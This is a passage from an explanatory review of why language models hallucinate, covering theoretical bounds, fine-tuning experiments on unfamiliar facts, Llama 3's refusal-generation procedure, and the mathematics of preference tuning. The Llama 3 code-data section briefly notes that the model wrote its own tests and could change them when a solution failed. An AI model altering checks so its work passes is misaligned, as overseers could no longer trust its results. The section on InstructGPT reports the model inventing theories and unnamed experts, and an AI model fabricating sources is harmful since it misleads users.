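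"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" also identifies errors that its theorem does not explain. There is no statistical reason for a base model to make errors on facts that follow from rules, such as 572 < 120523, or on arbitrary facts that the corpus repeats. Academic article titles usually appear in several places because authors and publishers advertise them. When a model invents an article, the cause may be limited capacity, since its parameters must also store many other kinds of information.

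Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. The theorem already allows for such answers and excludes them from the count of singletons. A model that matches the corpus produces them about as often as they appear there, which is rarely, because people who don't know a birthday seldom write a sentence saying so.

### Models that escape the bound

Kalai and colleagues do not claim that every language model must hallucinate. They describe a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system makes no errors, and neither does a model that always says "I don't know".

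These systems avoid errors by having a large δ. In the birthday example, a model could give the right date for everyone in its training text and say "I don't know" about everyone else. All its output would lie above the threshold. But if the corpus always gives dates, the fifth of its statements that concern new people would lie below the threshold, because the model gives those dates a probability of zero. δ would therefore be about 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate. Most users would want this model, and its only failure is that it imitates the corpus poorly.

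Base models that are calibrated to their training text therefore inevitably make errors, but others can avoid them. In the peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". They attribute the hallucinations that remain after post-training largely to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

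*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that hallucination is inevitable for any language model. Its first proof takes a list of all possible models, picks one input for each, and defines the correct answer to that input as something other than the model's output, so every model on the list is wrong somewhere. This proves that for any such list there could be a set of facts that every model on it gets wrong somewhere, but not that the facts people ask about form such a set. The second proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish running and which no algorithm can solve for all programs. This proof requires the model to answer yes or no each time, so it does not cover a model that can decline to answer.

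However, giving up calibration is not enough to prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, work within Kalai and Vempala's framework and define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because all the training data is true. They prove that a model that innovates will also hallucinate with high probability, since true statements are rare among all possible statements and the framework gives a model no way to identify which unseen ones are true. This holds even if the model is badly calibrated. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model continues to innovate.

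Avoiding errors narrows the range of a model's output. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies this trade-off in an abstract setting, where a generator sees examples from an unknown set of valid strings and must produce more of them. For any error rate above zero and any breadth of coverage up to one half, there is a family of such sets for which a generator can achieve both. No generator can cover that family more broadly, whatever its error rate, or make fewer errors, however narrow its output.

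### How realistic the assumptions are

All these proofs use simplified versions of the training data and of the questions people ask models. In a talk, Vempala described the work by Kalai and colleagues as "entirely theoretical".

The assumption of error-free data is meant to make the model's task easier. Kalai and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that errors in the corpus would increase the model's error rate. This is reasonable for common misconceptions, which base models reproduce. It may be less accurate for scattered mistakes, since Krestnikov found that small models partly discount errors that follow no pattern.

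The theorem also assumes that each fact has one correct answer with only one wording, such as a birthday in a fixed format. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations for facts that people can phrase in many ways. A whole biography fits the framework only if a single falsehood makes the entire text an error, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

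The theorem also assumes that users ask about subjects in the same proportions as they appear in the corpus. A base model's error rate could be well below the singleton rate of its training text if users mostly ask about famous people, or well above it if they mostly ask about their neighbours. The theorem therefore cannot predict how often users of a particular chatbot will see a false statement, even before post-training changes the model.

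The result may depend most on the assumption that the corpus gives no clue about unseen facts. Das and Srivastava point out that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no semantic notion of truth. In that framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce, and every statement outside the corpus is equally likely to be a fact. This last assumption is nearly true for birthdays but wrong for much of science, where known results make some new claims more plausible than others.

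*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the original assumption, a model would have almost no chance of stating a truth it had not seen. The paper replaces that assumption with a "frontier" of candidate statements, each of which has a moderate probability of being true given the training data. If that probability is one half, a model will produce on average one discovery for every falsehood on the frontier, and if it is one fifth, one discovery for every four falsehoods.

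The researchers tested the idea by training models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and DNA sequence changes that would produce a specified regulatory activity. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more one-off facts consistently led to more discoveries in two families of models. The relationship weakened when the researchers repeated the training data, which made the models less calibrated. On this account, one-off facts lead a model to produce more statements that were not in its training data, and the subject determines how many of them are true.

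### Experiments on the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the monofact rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. They trained these on 10,000 movie records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied the monofact rate from 0 to 100 per cent by changing how often records repeated. As the monofact rate increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

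Hallucination rose more slowly than the monofact rate. This is compatible with the theorem because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns also tried to find exact coefficients for the monofact rate and miscalibration, but these varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they treated the bound as a qualitative guide.

They next fine-tuned four small transformers, two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, on 10,000 invented biographies with attributes such as birth date, college and employer. The loss was ordinary cross-entropy. The models again hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once in the data.

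To test the role of calibration separately, Miao and Kearns held the monofact rate fixed and repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times near the end of training. The smallest T5 model became less calibrated, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 per cent. Its accuracy when prompted for a particular fact stayed at about the same level as before the repetition. With ordinary training, accuracy continued to improve slowly, but the hallucination rate remained higher. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it generates uncertain ones less often.

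Late repetition worked for T5 but made the two GPT-2 models, which have the same general design as most chatbots, hallucinate more. Early repetition reduced their hallucination by 8 to 10 per cent. Both ways of reducing hallucination may make a model state the repeated facts too often, and heavy repetition could make it worse at learning general rules.

These experiments support the direction of the theory's prediction in small models with artificial data. They do not measure the singleton rate of a real web corpus or show that it predicts the errors of a large base model. The published study was also not fully independent of the theorists. It lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, and its acknowledgments credit both men for discussions.

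Some errors probably have a different cause. Besides their questions about similar scientists, Hu and colleagues wrote 500 about everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Error rates on the 500 questions were 3.6 per cent for Gemini, 8.8 per cent for GPT, 16.2 per cent for Claude and 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek. These questions don't require a one-off fact, so the singleton rate cannot account for the mistakes. Hu and colleagues again blame a common association, here between short distances and walking.

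### Whether a model trained on likelihood still tracks truth

Although a base model has to make errors, its probabilities can indicate which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The best-known evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. They show that the model was well calibrated on four-option multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards.

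Kalai and Vempala present the graphs as consistent with their theory, in which post-training reduces hallucination but makes the model less calibrated. But they note that the graphs measure calibration on a multiple-choice test, while their theorem concerns freely generated text. A model that became less calibrated in free text by learning to abstain about unknown birthdays would not necessarily become less calibrated on questions that offer only four letters to choose from. The graphs therefore show that GPT-4's post-training distorted its confidence, but not that this prevented any false statements.

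This also explains why the advice that a good model should be poorly calibrated only seems contradictory. A model that says "I don't know" about unfamiliar birthdays departs from the corpus, which gives dates. It could still be perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense if it reported a confidence of 1 in 365 whenever a user asked it to guess a date.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, gave early evidence that this second kind of calibration extends beyond multiple-choice tests. The researchers had models propose an answer to an open question and then estimate the probability that it was true. Larger models did this fairly well. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before proposing an answer. That ability partly carried over to new kinds of tasks, though the predicted probabilities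 were less reliable there.

Inconsistency between answers can provide a similar signal. Kalai and colleagues had four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer 4,326 factual questions twice each. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors for every model, but it also reduced the number of correct answers, because a model sometimes gives a right answer and a wrong one to the same question. All four models had already been post-trained, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the signal is after pretraining alone.

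In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small classifier to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The classifier did considerably better than chance. But the researchers supplied the "true" and "false" labels, so its success shows only that the activations contain information related to truth, which could include how familiar a statement is.

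In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues found that classifiers trained to detect truthfulness on one dataset generalised poorly to others. They concluded that models encode truthfulness in several ways that depend on the task, rather than through one general signal. They also found cases in which a model's activations indicated the right answer although it repeatedly generated a wrong one. In 2025, Park and colleagues added a learned adjustment to a model's activations to move truthful and fabricated outputs further apart. Miao and Kearns describe the result as separable clusters. The method makes detection easier, but because it changes the activations, it is weaker evidence that pretraining had already separated the two.

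Signals like these are compatible with the theorem. Kalai and Vempala expect that even an ideal, superintelligent model would hallucinate if its goal were predictive accuracy. Suppose a base model is continuing an obituary of someone absent from its training text, and its activations clearly indicate that it has no information about the date of birth. Obituaries nearly always give a date of birth, so the model's expected loss is lower if it puts most of its probability on dates than on an admission that the date is unknown.

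## Supervised fine-tuning copies demonstrations, accurate or not

A base model that gives a date of birth in every obituary it writes is imitating obituaries. Supervised fine-tuning gives it different examples to imitate. The effect on accuracy depends on those examples and on what the model had already learned, so even training on only true answers can make it produce more false statements.

### The pretraining loss, applied to answers

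Each example has a prompt x and a written answer made up of T tokens, y₁ to y_T. The loss is:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but usually counts only the tokens of the answer. The prompt affects the probabilities of those tokens, but the model is not trained to write prompts. Welleck (2025), in the Carnegie Mellon University lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the result as learning to "imitate" the behaviour in the dataset.

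Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with a probability of 0.9 for Canberra and 0.05 for Sydney. The loss is 0.11 if the written answer is "Canberra" and 3.00 if it is "Sydney". Training raises the written token's score, the number that the model converts into a probability, in proportion to one minus the token's current probability. That factor is 0.1 for Canberra and 0.95 for Sydney. A false demonstration changes this model far more than a true one, because the model already gives the true answer.

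The loss also penalises true answers that differ in wording from the demonstration. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, mentions this as a common objection to supervised fine-tuning, but does not find it very convincing because the method works well in practice.

Any aim at accuracy therefore has to come from whoever writes and checks the answers. People wrote the answers for InstructGPT, while for Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta generated most of them with other versions of the model. For each prompt its annotators had collected, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers from its latest chat model and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The model then learned to copy the answer that raters would probably have preferred.

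Meta also filtered these examples for quality. Llama 3 graded general English answers on a three-point scale covering accuracy, instruction-following and tone, while the reward model gave its own score. The two scores often differed, and Meta kept any example that got full marks from Llama 3 or a reward-model score in the top quarter. An answer that lost marks for accuracy could therefore still enter the training data.

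Meta applied a stricter check to about a million synthetic conversations about programming. Llama 3 wrote a solution and a set of tests, a program ran them, and Llama 3 revised its work if anything failed. Only conversations that passed every check became training examples. About 20 per cent of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. This process ties the choice of examples to whether the code works, though imperfectly, since Llama 3 wrote the tests and could change them when a solution failed. The loss is the same for these examples as for the general answers.

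### When the writer knows more than the model

Checking every answer would remove false demonstrations. But in a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, argued that true demonstrations can also teach a model to make things up. Berkeley News covered the lecture in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. Others had already raised the idea, including Leo Gao in a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum. The argument has five premises.

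1. Fine-tuning trains a model to give the written answer to each question.
2. Some of the written answers contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining.
3. The writers cannot tell which answers these are, because they do not know what the model knows.
4. On these examples, training pushes the model to give a specific answer to a question it cannot answer.
5. The model generalises from its examples to new questions.

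Therefore fine-tuning on true answers can teach a model to answer without knowing.

The Decoder, a news site, reports two of Schulman's examples. One asks for the genre of Star Wars, which a base model has learned from its training text. The other asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model has never seen the answer, "Solo".

Suppose that, before fine-tuning, the model answers each question directly 60 per cent of the time and otherwise says something else, such as "I don't know". Its direct answers always get the genre right, but they name "Solo" only one time in a thousand on the film question. Its loss is 0.51 on the genre question and 7.42 on the film question. If it learns to answer directly every time, both losses fall by 0.51. It then gives the correct genre for Star Wars more often, but when asked about Han Solo, it mostly replaces admissions of ignorance with invented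 titles.

Memorising the title would reduce the loss on the film question further, to nearly zero, but would help with only that question, whereas always answering reduces the loss on every example that contains a direct answer. Goldberg, whose essay restates and extends Schulman's argument, also distinguishes memorising from generalising. Memorising the question and its answer does no harm, but fine-tuning is meant to make the model generalise, and that causes the problem.

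A model can also learn to withhold correct answers if a writer demonstrates "I don't know" for questions that the model could have answered. Both problems can arise when another model writes the demonstrations. Schulman predicted that small models trained to copy ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because they store fewer facts than ChatGPT.

The argument applies only to questions that a model must answer from memory. Goldberg notes that summarising a supplied text or writing a story does not depend on stored facts in the same way.

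Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning can change all of a model's parameters, so it could add the missing fact, as pretraining does. The second was that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, the supervised fine-tuned model made up information less often than the base model. However, that comparison measured faithfulness to a supplied text, which Goldberg's argument does not cover. Testing the first objection required an experiment that tracked whether a model had learned the new facts.

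### Training on facts the model did not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran such an experiment on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They used short questions built from the database Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and the written answers were correct according to the database.

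To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of four example questions and answers. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer, along with 16 answers drawn at random, making 170 attempts per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

- **Highly known:** the most probable answer was right with every set of examples. The model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind.
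- **Maybe known:** it was right with some sets. For the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes gave Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan.
- **Weakly known:** it was never right, but some random answers were. The model occasionally said that Scott McGrew is a journalist.
- **Unknown:** all 170 attempts were wrong. The model placed Benedict, which is in Hubbard County, in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

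About 36 per cent of the questions were unknown. Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions. They measured accuracy on separate questions when the model performed best on a development set, after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, and again after 50 passes, when it reproduced every training answer.

The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. When it performed best, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the unknown examples clearly hurt accuracy. With a dataset that was half known and half unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0 per cent at the best point to 38.8 per cent at the end.

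This answers the objection that fine-tuning could simply add the missing facts. It did add them, and the damage appeared as it did so. A linear model fitted the relationship well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

According to this fit, each tenth of the dataset made up of newly learned facts lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, while each tenth made up of known facts raised it by about 0.7.

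The effect was largest when Gekhman and colleagues trained the model on a single category. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on all test questions and on those it had known best before fine-tuning.

| Training examples | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, best point | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
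| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 passes through true answers that were new to it, the model got nearly half of its best-known facts wrong. Accuracy was highest after training on "maybe known" examples rather than the best-known ones, mainly because they helped with other facts that the model recalled unreliably. Fine-tuning can therefore improve accuracy without adding knowledge, by making existing knowledge easier to retrieve.

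Learning unknown examples also reduced accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from the training data. On seven relations that Gekhman and colleagues had held back, the slope was shallower, at −3.0 instead of −8.3, but still negative. They interpret this as the model learning a general behaviour of giving answers that its knowledge does not support.

This result differs somewhat from Schulman's prediction. He was concerned that a model would guess when it ought to abstain, whereas Gekhman and colleagues mostly measured the loss of answers that the model used to get right. A model can become more willing to guess without forgetting who founded Science of Mind. One possible explanation for the forgetting comes from a 2025 experiment by Sun and colleagues, which *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises. After a model learned new facts, the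 names in them became much more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has learned about Hubbard County might then say that other places are there too.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, now several generations old, and only on short answers. But other studies support their findings. Gekhman and colleagues cite Ghosal and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on well-known facts produced more factual models than fine-tuning on obscure ones. Another 2024 experiment, by Ren and others (not the MASK benchmark team), reached similar conclusions using multiple-choice questions and shorter training runs. FLAME, a 2024 project on factual alignment, found that fine-tuning on demonstrations written with the help of retrieved documents made a model less factual.

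### What a model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the generalisation premise more directly. They proposed that a model learns a "blind guess" for the training questions it cannot answer, and falls back on that guess when it meets unfamiliar questions later. The blind guess is the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss across all the unfamiliar training examples:

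blind guess = the distribution P that minimises Σ loss(P, written answer)

In supervised fine-tuning, this distribution matches how often each answer appears among the unfamiliar examples. If half of them have the answer B and half have C, the best guess gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each, for an average loss of 0.69. Giving A, B, C and D a probability of 0.25 each would result in a loss of 1.39.

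Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on two sets of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In the first set, the answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, the answers to unfamiliar questions were only B or C. Both resulting models favoured the correct letter on new questions that were familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set drifted towards giving all four letters equal probability, while the model trained on the second drifted towards splitting the probability equally between B and C.

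They then used TriviaQA, where answers are free text, to test whether the same mechanism could lead a model to answer "I don't know". One model, trained on the correct answer to every question, gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, increasingly said "I don't know" instead. A third was trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen questions, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

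Adding expressions of doubt to the dataset therefore fixes the problem only if they are paired with questions that this particular model can't answer. Schulman had expected supervised examples to teach a model how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning to teach it when. In this experiment, supervised examples taught both, because they were based on a prior check of what the model knew.

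The mechanism does not depend on cross-entropy. Kang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Random guessing on a four-option question averages −1.75 under this scheme. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward for abstaining was −3, and abstained when it was 0. In both cases, the models defaulted to the response with the highest average reward on the questions they could not answer.

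A reward model can have the same mismatch with its training data. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on passages from GPT-3.5, which included true statements that the reward model could not recognise as true. It learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores and greatly overestimated their accuracy. They trained another on passages from its own base model. Unfamiliar claims in those passages were usually false, so it learned to give such claims low scores.

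The researchers used each reward model to train a model to write short biographies and plot summaries, and an automated checker measured the share of statements that were true. After supervised fine-tuning alone, that share was 47 per cent for biographies and 45 per cent for plots. Training with the GPT-3.5-based reward model raised these figures to 53 and 54 per cent, and training with the more cautious reward model raised them to 64 and 80 per cent. The model trained with the cautious one improved mostly by making fewer false statements, while making about as many true ones.

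In these experiments, Kang and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model separately for each task. They note that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. For example, a user might ask about a politician whose party the model can state correctly but whose birthplace it cannot.

### Teaching a model when to answer

Premise 3 is the easiest for a developer to change. The people who write demonstrations may not know which questions a model can already answer correctly, but the developer can test this before fine-tuning it.

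*R-Tuning* (2023), an early method of this kind, fine-tuned base models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters to express uncertainty about questions outside their knowledge. The main version kept the correct answers as training targets and added a statement of confidence. A variant, R-Tuning-R, taught the model to refuse outright. On questions with no answer, R-Tuning-R refused very often, while the base models and ordinary fine-tuned models seldom did.

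Gekhman and colleagues tried a similar change. They took the dataset that was half known and half unknown and replaced every unknown answer with "I don't know". At its best, the model answered 58.7 per cent of test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. That is about 36 per cent of all questions, compared with 43 per cent after training on the original dataset. Wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 per cent of all questions, so the change made the model more truthful, although it gave fewer correct answers. The change also prevented most of the decline from longer training. After 50 passes, 61.8 per cent of the model's answers were still right, although it answered slightly fewer questions.

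Llama 3 shows that a major developer has included such a method in a released model. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta used their findings when it designed the model's fine-tuning. Meta adopted the principle that post-training should help a model recognise what it knows, instead of adding knowledge. It published a procedure with six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
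3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as a reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

Suppose a passage says that Benedict is in Hubbard County. If Llama 3 keeps placing it elsewhere, Meta creates a training example in which the model declines to answer. The procedure doesn't call for a refusal if some of the sampled answers say Hubbard County, because the model is then not consistently wrong. It also doesn't call for one if the model already says it is unsure, because that answer is not informative.

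Training on the refusal teaches the model when to answer. It cannot teach the model where Benedict is, because the refusal does not mention Hubbard County. In this report's terms, the procedure aims at truthfulness. It can raise the share of the model's answers that are accurate, but not the number of questions the model can answer correctly.

The question always comes from the pretraining data, so the refusals cover facts that the model had a chance to learn but cannot recall. If Kang and colleagues are right about blind guesses, the model should also refuse more often when asked about facts that were never in its training text, which would address some of the errors that the singleton argument predicts.

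The check is only as reliable as the passage and the judge. If the passage is wrong and the model consistently answers correctly, Llama 3 may mark that answer as an error and write a refusal. Meta acknowledged that pretraining data is not always correct or consistent, so it also collected a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. Unlike the refusals, these labels could in principle correct what the model says about a subject.

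The procedure is better described as part of post-training than as a separate stage, because it has no loss of its own and its output joins a much larger collection of examples. Meta's main fine-tuning data was 52.7 per cent general English, 21.2 per cent reasoning and tool use, and 14.9 per cent code, and the breakdown had no separate category for factuality. Meta ran six rounds of post-training, each with new data, and devoted none of them to facts.

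Still, Llama 3's supervised fine-tuning aimed at accuracy in one sense. The loss trains the model to copy a refusal like any other response, but Meta selected the refusals by comparing the model's answers with a source. If the model had answered correctly, Meta would have had no reason to create a refusal example. The choice of data therefore responded to facts, though only for the part of the dataset that this procedure produced.

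Other researchers have used similar checks to filter data instead of writing refusals. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimate how familiar a model is with each instruction and its answer, and select examples that match what the model has already learned. Filtering avoids teaching the model to guess, but it also removes questions that could have taught it to express doubt.

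All these methods depend on separating what a model knows from what it doesn't, which is hard to do reliably. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of detecting gaps in a model's knowledge. One asks the model to state its confidence. Another adds "none of the above" to a multiple-choice question and takes that choice to mean the model doesn't know the answer. For the model Mistral-7B, these two methods agreed on 54 per cent of questions from MMLU but only 7 per cent of questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Even within a single method, just reordering the options could change which answers the model appeared to know.

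Gekhman and colleagues and Meta compared a model's repeated answers with a reference, an approach that Zhao and colleagues did not test. It should be more reliable, but it depends on how much the model is sampled. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten sets of examples per question, they misclassified as unknown more facts that the model could later recall. With all ten, the fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2 per cent of the "unknown" test questions correctly. Sorting the full dataset this carefully took more than 15 million runs of the model, and every answer in the dataset was short enough to compare directly with a database entry.

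## Preference tuning rewards what raters approve

In preference tuning, a rater picks the better of two answers. Raters can do this without a reference answer, which doesn't exist for most of what people ask a chatbot to write. An answer's truth therefore affects training only when it affects the rater's choice.

### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose a user asks for the birth date of the imaginary botanist, which is 12 October 1958. One answer is 3 May 1959, with no hedging. Another is "probably in October 1958, but I'm not certain." Raters see both, and 60 per cent prefer the confident false answer.

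A reward model gives each answer a number, r. Developers usually relate these numbers to raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a larger gap means a more lopsided choice. For each comparison, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

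This is a cross-entropy loss in which the rater's choice takes the place of the next token. For the two answers about the botanist, the average loss is −0.6 log σ(gap) − 0.4 log σ(−gap), where the gap is the false answer's reward minus the true answer's. The loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.6, so the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model then matches the raters' 60–40 split, much as a base model matches the proportions in its corpus. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) calls the quantity behind such choices a "true reward function", but "true" there means only that it represents human preferences.

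Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise the average of:

r(answer) − β × log(P(answer) / P₀(answer))

P₀ is the answer's probability under the model before this stage, and P is its current probability. The second term is the drift penalty, and β sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model could move towards strange answers that score highly only because the reward model was not trained on anything like them.

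The model that maximises this quantity has a simple form, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains:

P(answer) = P₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β) / Z

For each prompt, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model was equally likely to give either answer about the botanist. At the optimum, the false answer is exp(0.405/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as likely as the true one. When the model gives one of these two answers, it gives the false one about 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred it.

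The formula raises the raters' odds to the power of 1/β, whichever answer they prefer. If 60 per cent of them had preferred the true answer, tuning would have favoured the true answer by 58 to 1. The result also depends on the starting model. If it had favoured the true answer by 100 to 1, that answer would still lead by about 1.7 to 1 after tuning, even with 60 per cent of raters preferring the false one. This kind of amplification may help explain why GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning.

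OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT, which would put the optimum for the same pair above 600 million to 1. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and a reward model scores an answer using what it learned from thousands of other comparisons, rather than a poll of raters on that answer. The example shows which way training pushes and that a slight preference among raters is enough to create that push.

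### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to pursue the same target without a separate reward model. It starts from the optimum above. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) sets out the next step, which is to solve that equation for the reward:

r(answer) = β × log(P(answer) / P₀(answer)) + β × log Z

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

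loss = −log σ(β × [change in log P(preferred answer) − change in log P(rejected answer)])

In the botanist example, this loss is lowest when the bracket times β equals 0.405. With β at 0.1, the log odds must change by 4.05, which again makes the false answer 58 times as likely as the true one. In practice the two methods can produce different models, partly because direct preference optimisation usually uses a fixed set of comparisons, while reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes during training.

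PretrainRL uses the same loss, but with pairs in which the preferred answer is the correct one. Depending on how they choose the preferred answers, developers could therefore use this loss to train for approval, for correctness or, as some do, for a high score on an automated test of factuality.

### InstructGPT's raters and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to compare answers for InstructGPT, choosing people who had done well on a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. To save money, it had only one contractor judge most comparisons. When more than one contractor judged the same comparison, they agreed about 73 per cent of the time.

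OpenAI's published instructions for its contractors define a truthful output as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead the user. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the output should reject the premise, not reply that the reason is unclear. For most tasks, the instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They make an exception for an output that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject is high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice.

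However, those instructions were for the final evaluation. When contractors labelled the training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that a different order would have required difficult design decisions, such as when the model should refuse a request. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the evaluation because those were what they "really care about".

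The contractors also answered yes-or-no questions about individual outputs, including whether an output contained a hallucination, which here meant made-up information in a closed-domain task, such as summarising a supplied text. The reward model's loss uses only the rankings, not these answers, so a hallucination lowered an output's reward only to the extent that contractors ranked such outputs lower.

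The reinforcement learning objective combined the predicted preference, a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, and the likelihood of ordinary web text from pretraining. OpenAI added the last term because preference tuning had made the model worse at several public tests of reading and translation. OpenAI's explicit concern for truthfulness entered training through the people who wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers.

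### What InstructGPT gained

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. InstructGPT also made up information in 21 per cent of closed-domain outputs, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. This is a gain in faithfulness to the supplied text, not in factual accuracy, and supervised fine-tuning had already produced part of it.

Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's gains over GPT-3 on TruthfulQA as small but significant. The gains were a couple of percentage points smaller, but still significant, on the questions that had not been chosen for fooling GPT-3. The smallest InstructGPT model, however, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, and GPT-3 was worse at this.

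These results suggest that rewarding approval need not make a model less truthful. The contractors presumably disliked many of the falsehoods they noticed. But some of InstructGPT's mistakes suggest that the model also learned what looks truthful to a rater. OpenAI had told the contractors to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it invented theories and unnamed experts who held them, then cautiously added that no hard scientific evidence supported the theories.

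### Agreement with the user

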